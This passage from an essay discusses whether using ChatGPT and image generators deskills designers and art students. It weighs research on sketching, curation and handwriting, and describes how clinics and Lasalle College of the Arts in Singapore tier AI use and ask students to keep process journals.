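That comparison raises a problem the designer may not have intended, because junior designers learn partly by doing the work seniors find repetitive and may get less practice if ChatGPT does it. The warnings about deskilling come mainly from Shukla and colleagues themselves, who draw on research into older kinds of automation. They argue that sketching helps designers develop ideas, so those who sketch less may become worse at refining them. They also think faster work could remove the breaks in which people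 solve problems without consciously trying. These predictions are reasonable, but online posts can't show whether they are right, and Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have written some of the posts.

The optimists could be right about judgement and the pessimists about drawing. They disagree more deeply about whether good judgement depends on having made things. Ribeiro and colleagues regard prompting, selecting and curating as real skills, but different from making things, which teaches people through mistakes and the resistance of the material. The handwriting experiments give each side some support, because children who typed letters could learn to recognise them without being able to write them. In the same way, a learner might become good at choosing pictures for a book cover without being able to draw a mug.

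Some institutions are trying to preserve both kinds of skill. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that clinics schedule regular practice with the AI off and record doctors' performance with and without it. The Straits Times' *How arts schools in Singapore are adapting to AI and grading creativity* (2026) reports that Lasalle College of the Arts sorts assignments into three tiers. The lowest bans generative AI or allows very little, the middle allows it as support, and the highest requires students to use it creatively. Most of the college's programmes also ask students to keep journals of how they made their work, including failures.

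Teachers at Lasalle and two other arts schools in Singapore consider judgement and critical thinking as important as technique. A student's journal can show a tutor that the student made thirty sketches before turning to an image generator, which the finished picture would not show. How much Lasalle's students draw will depend largely on how many of their assignments fall into the lowest tier.
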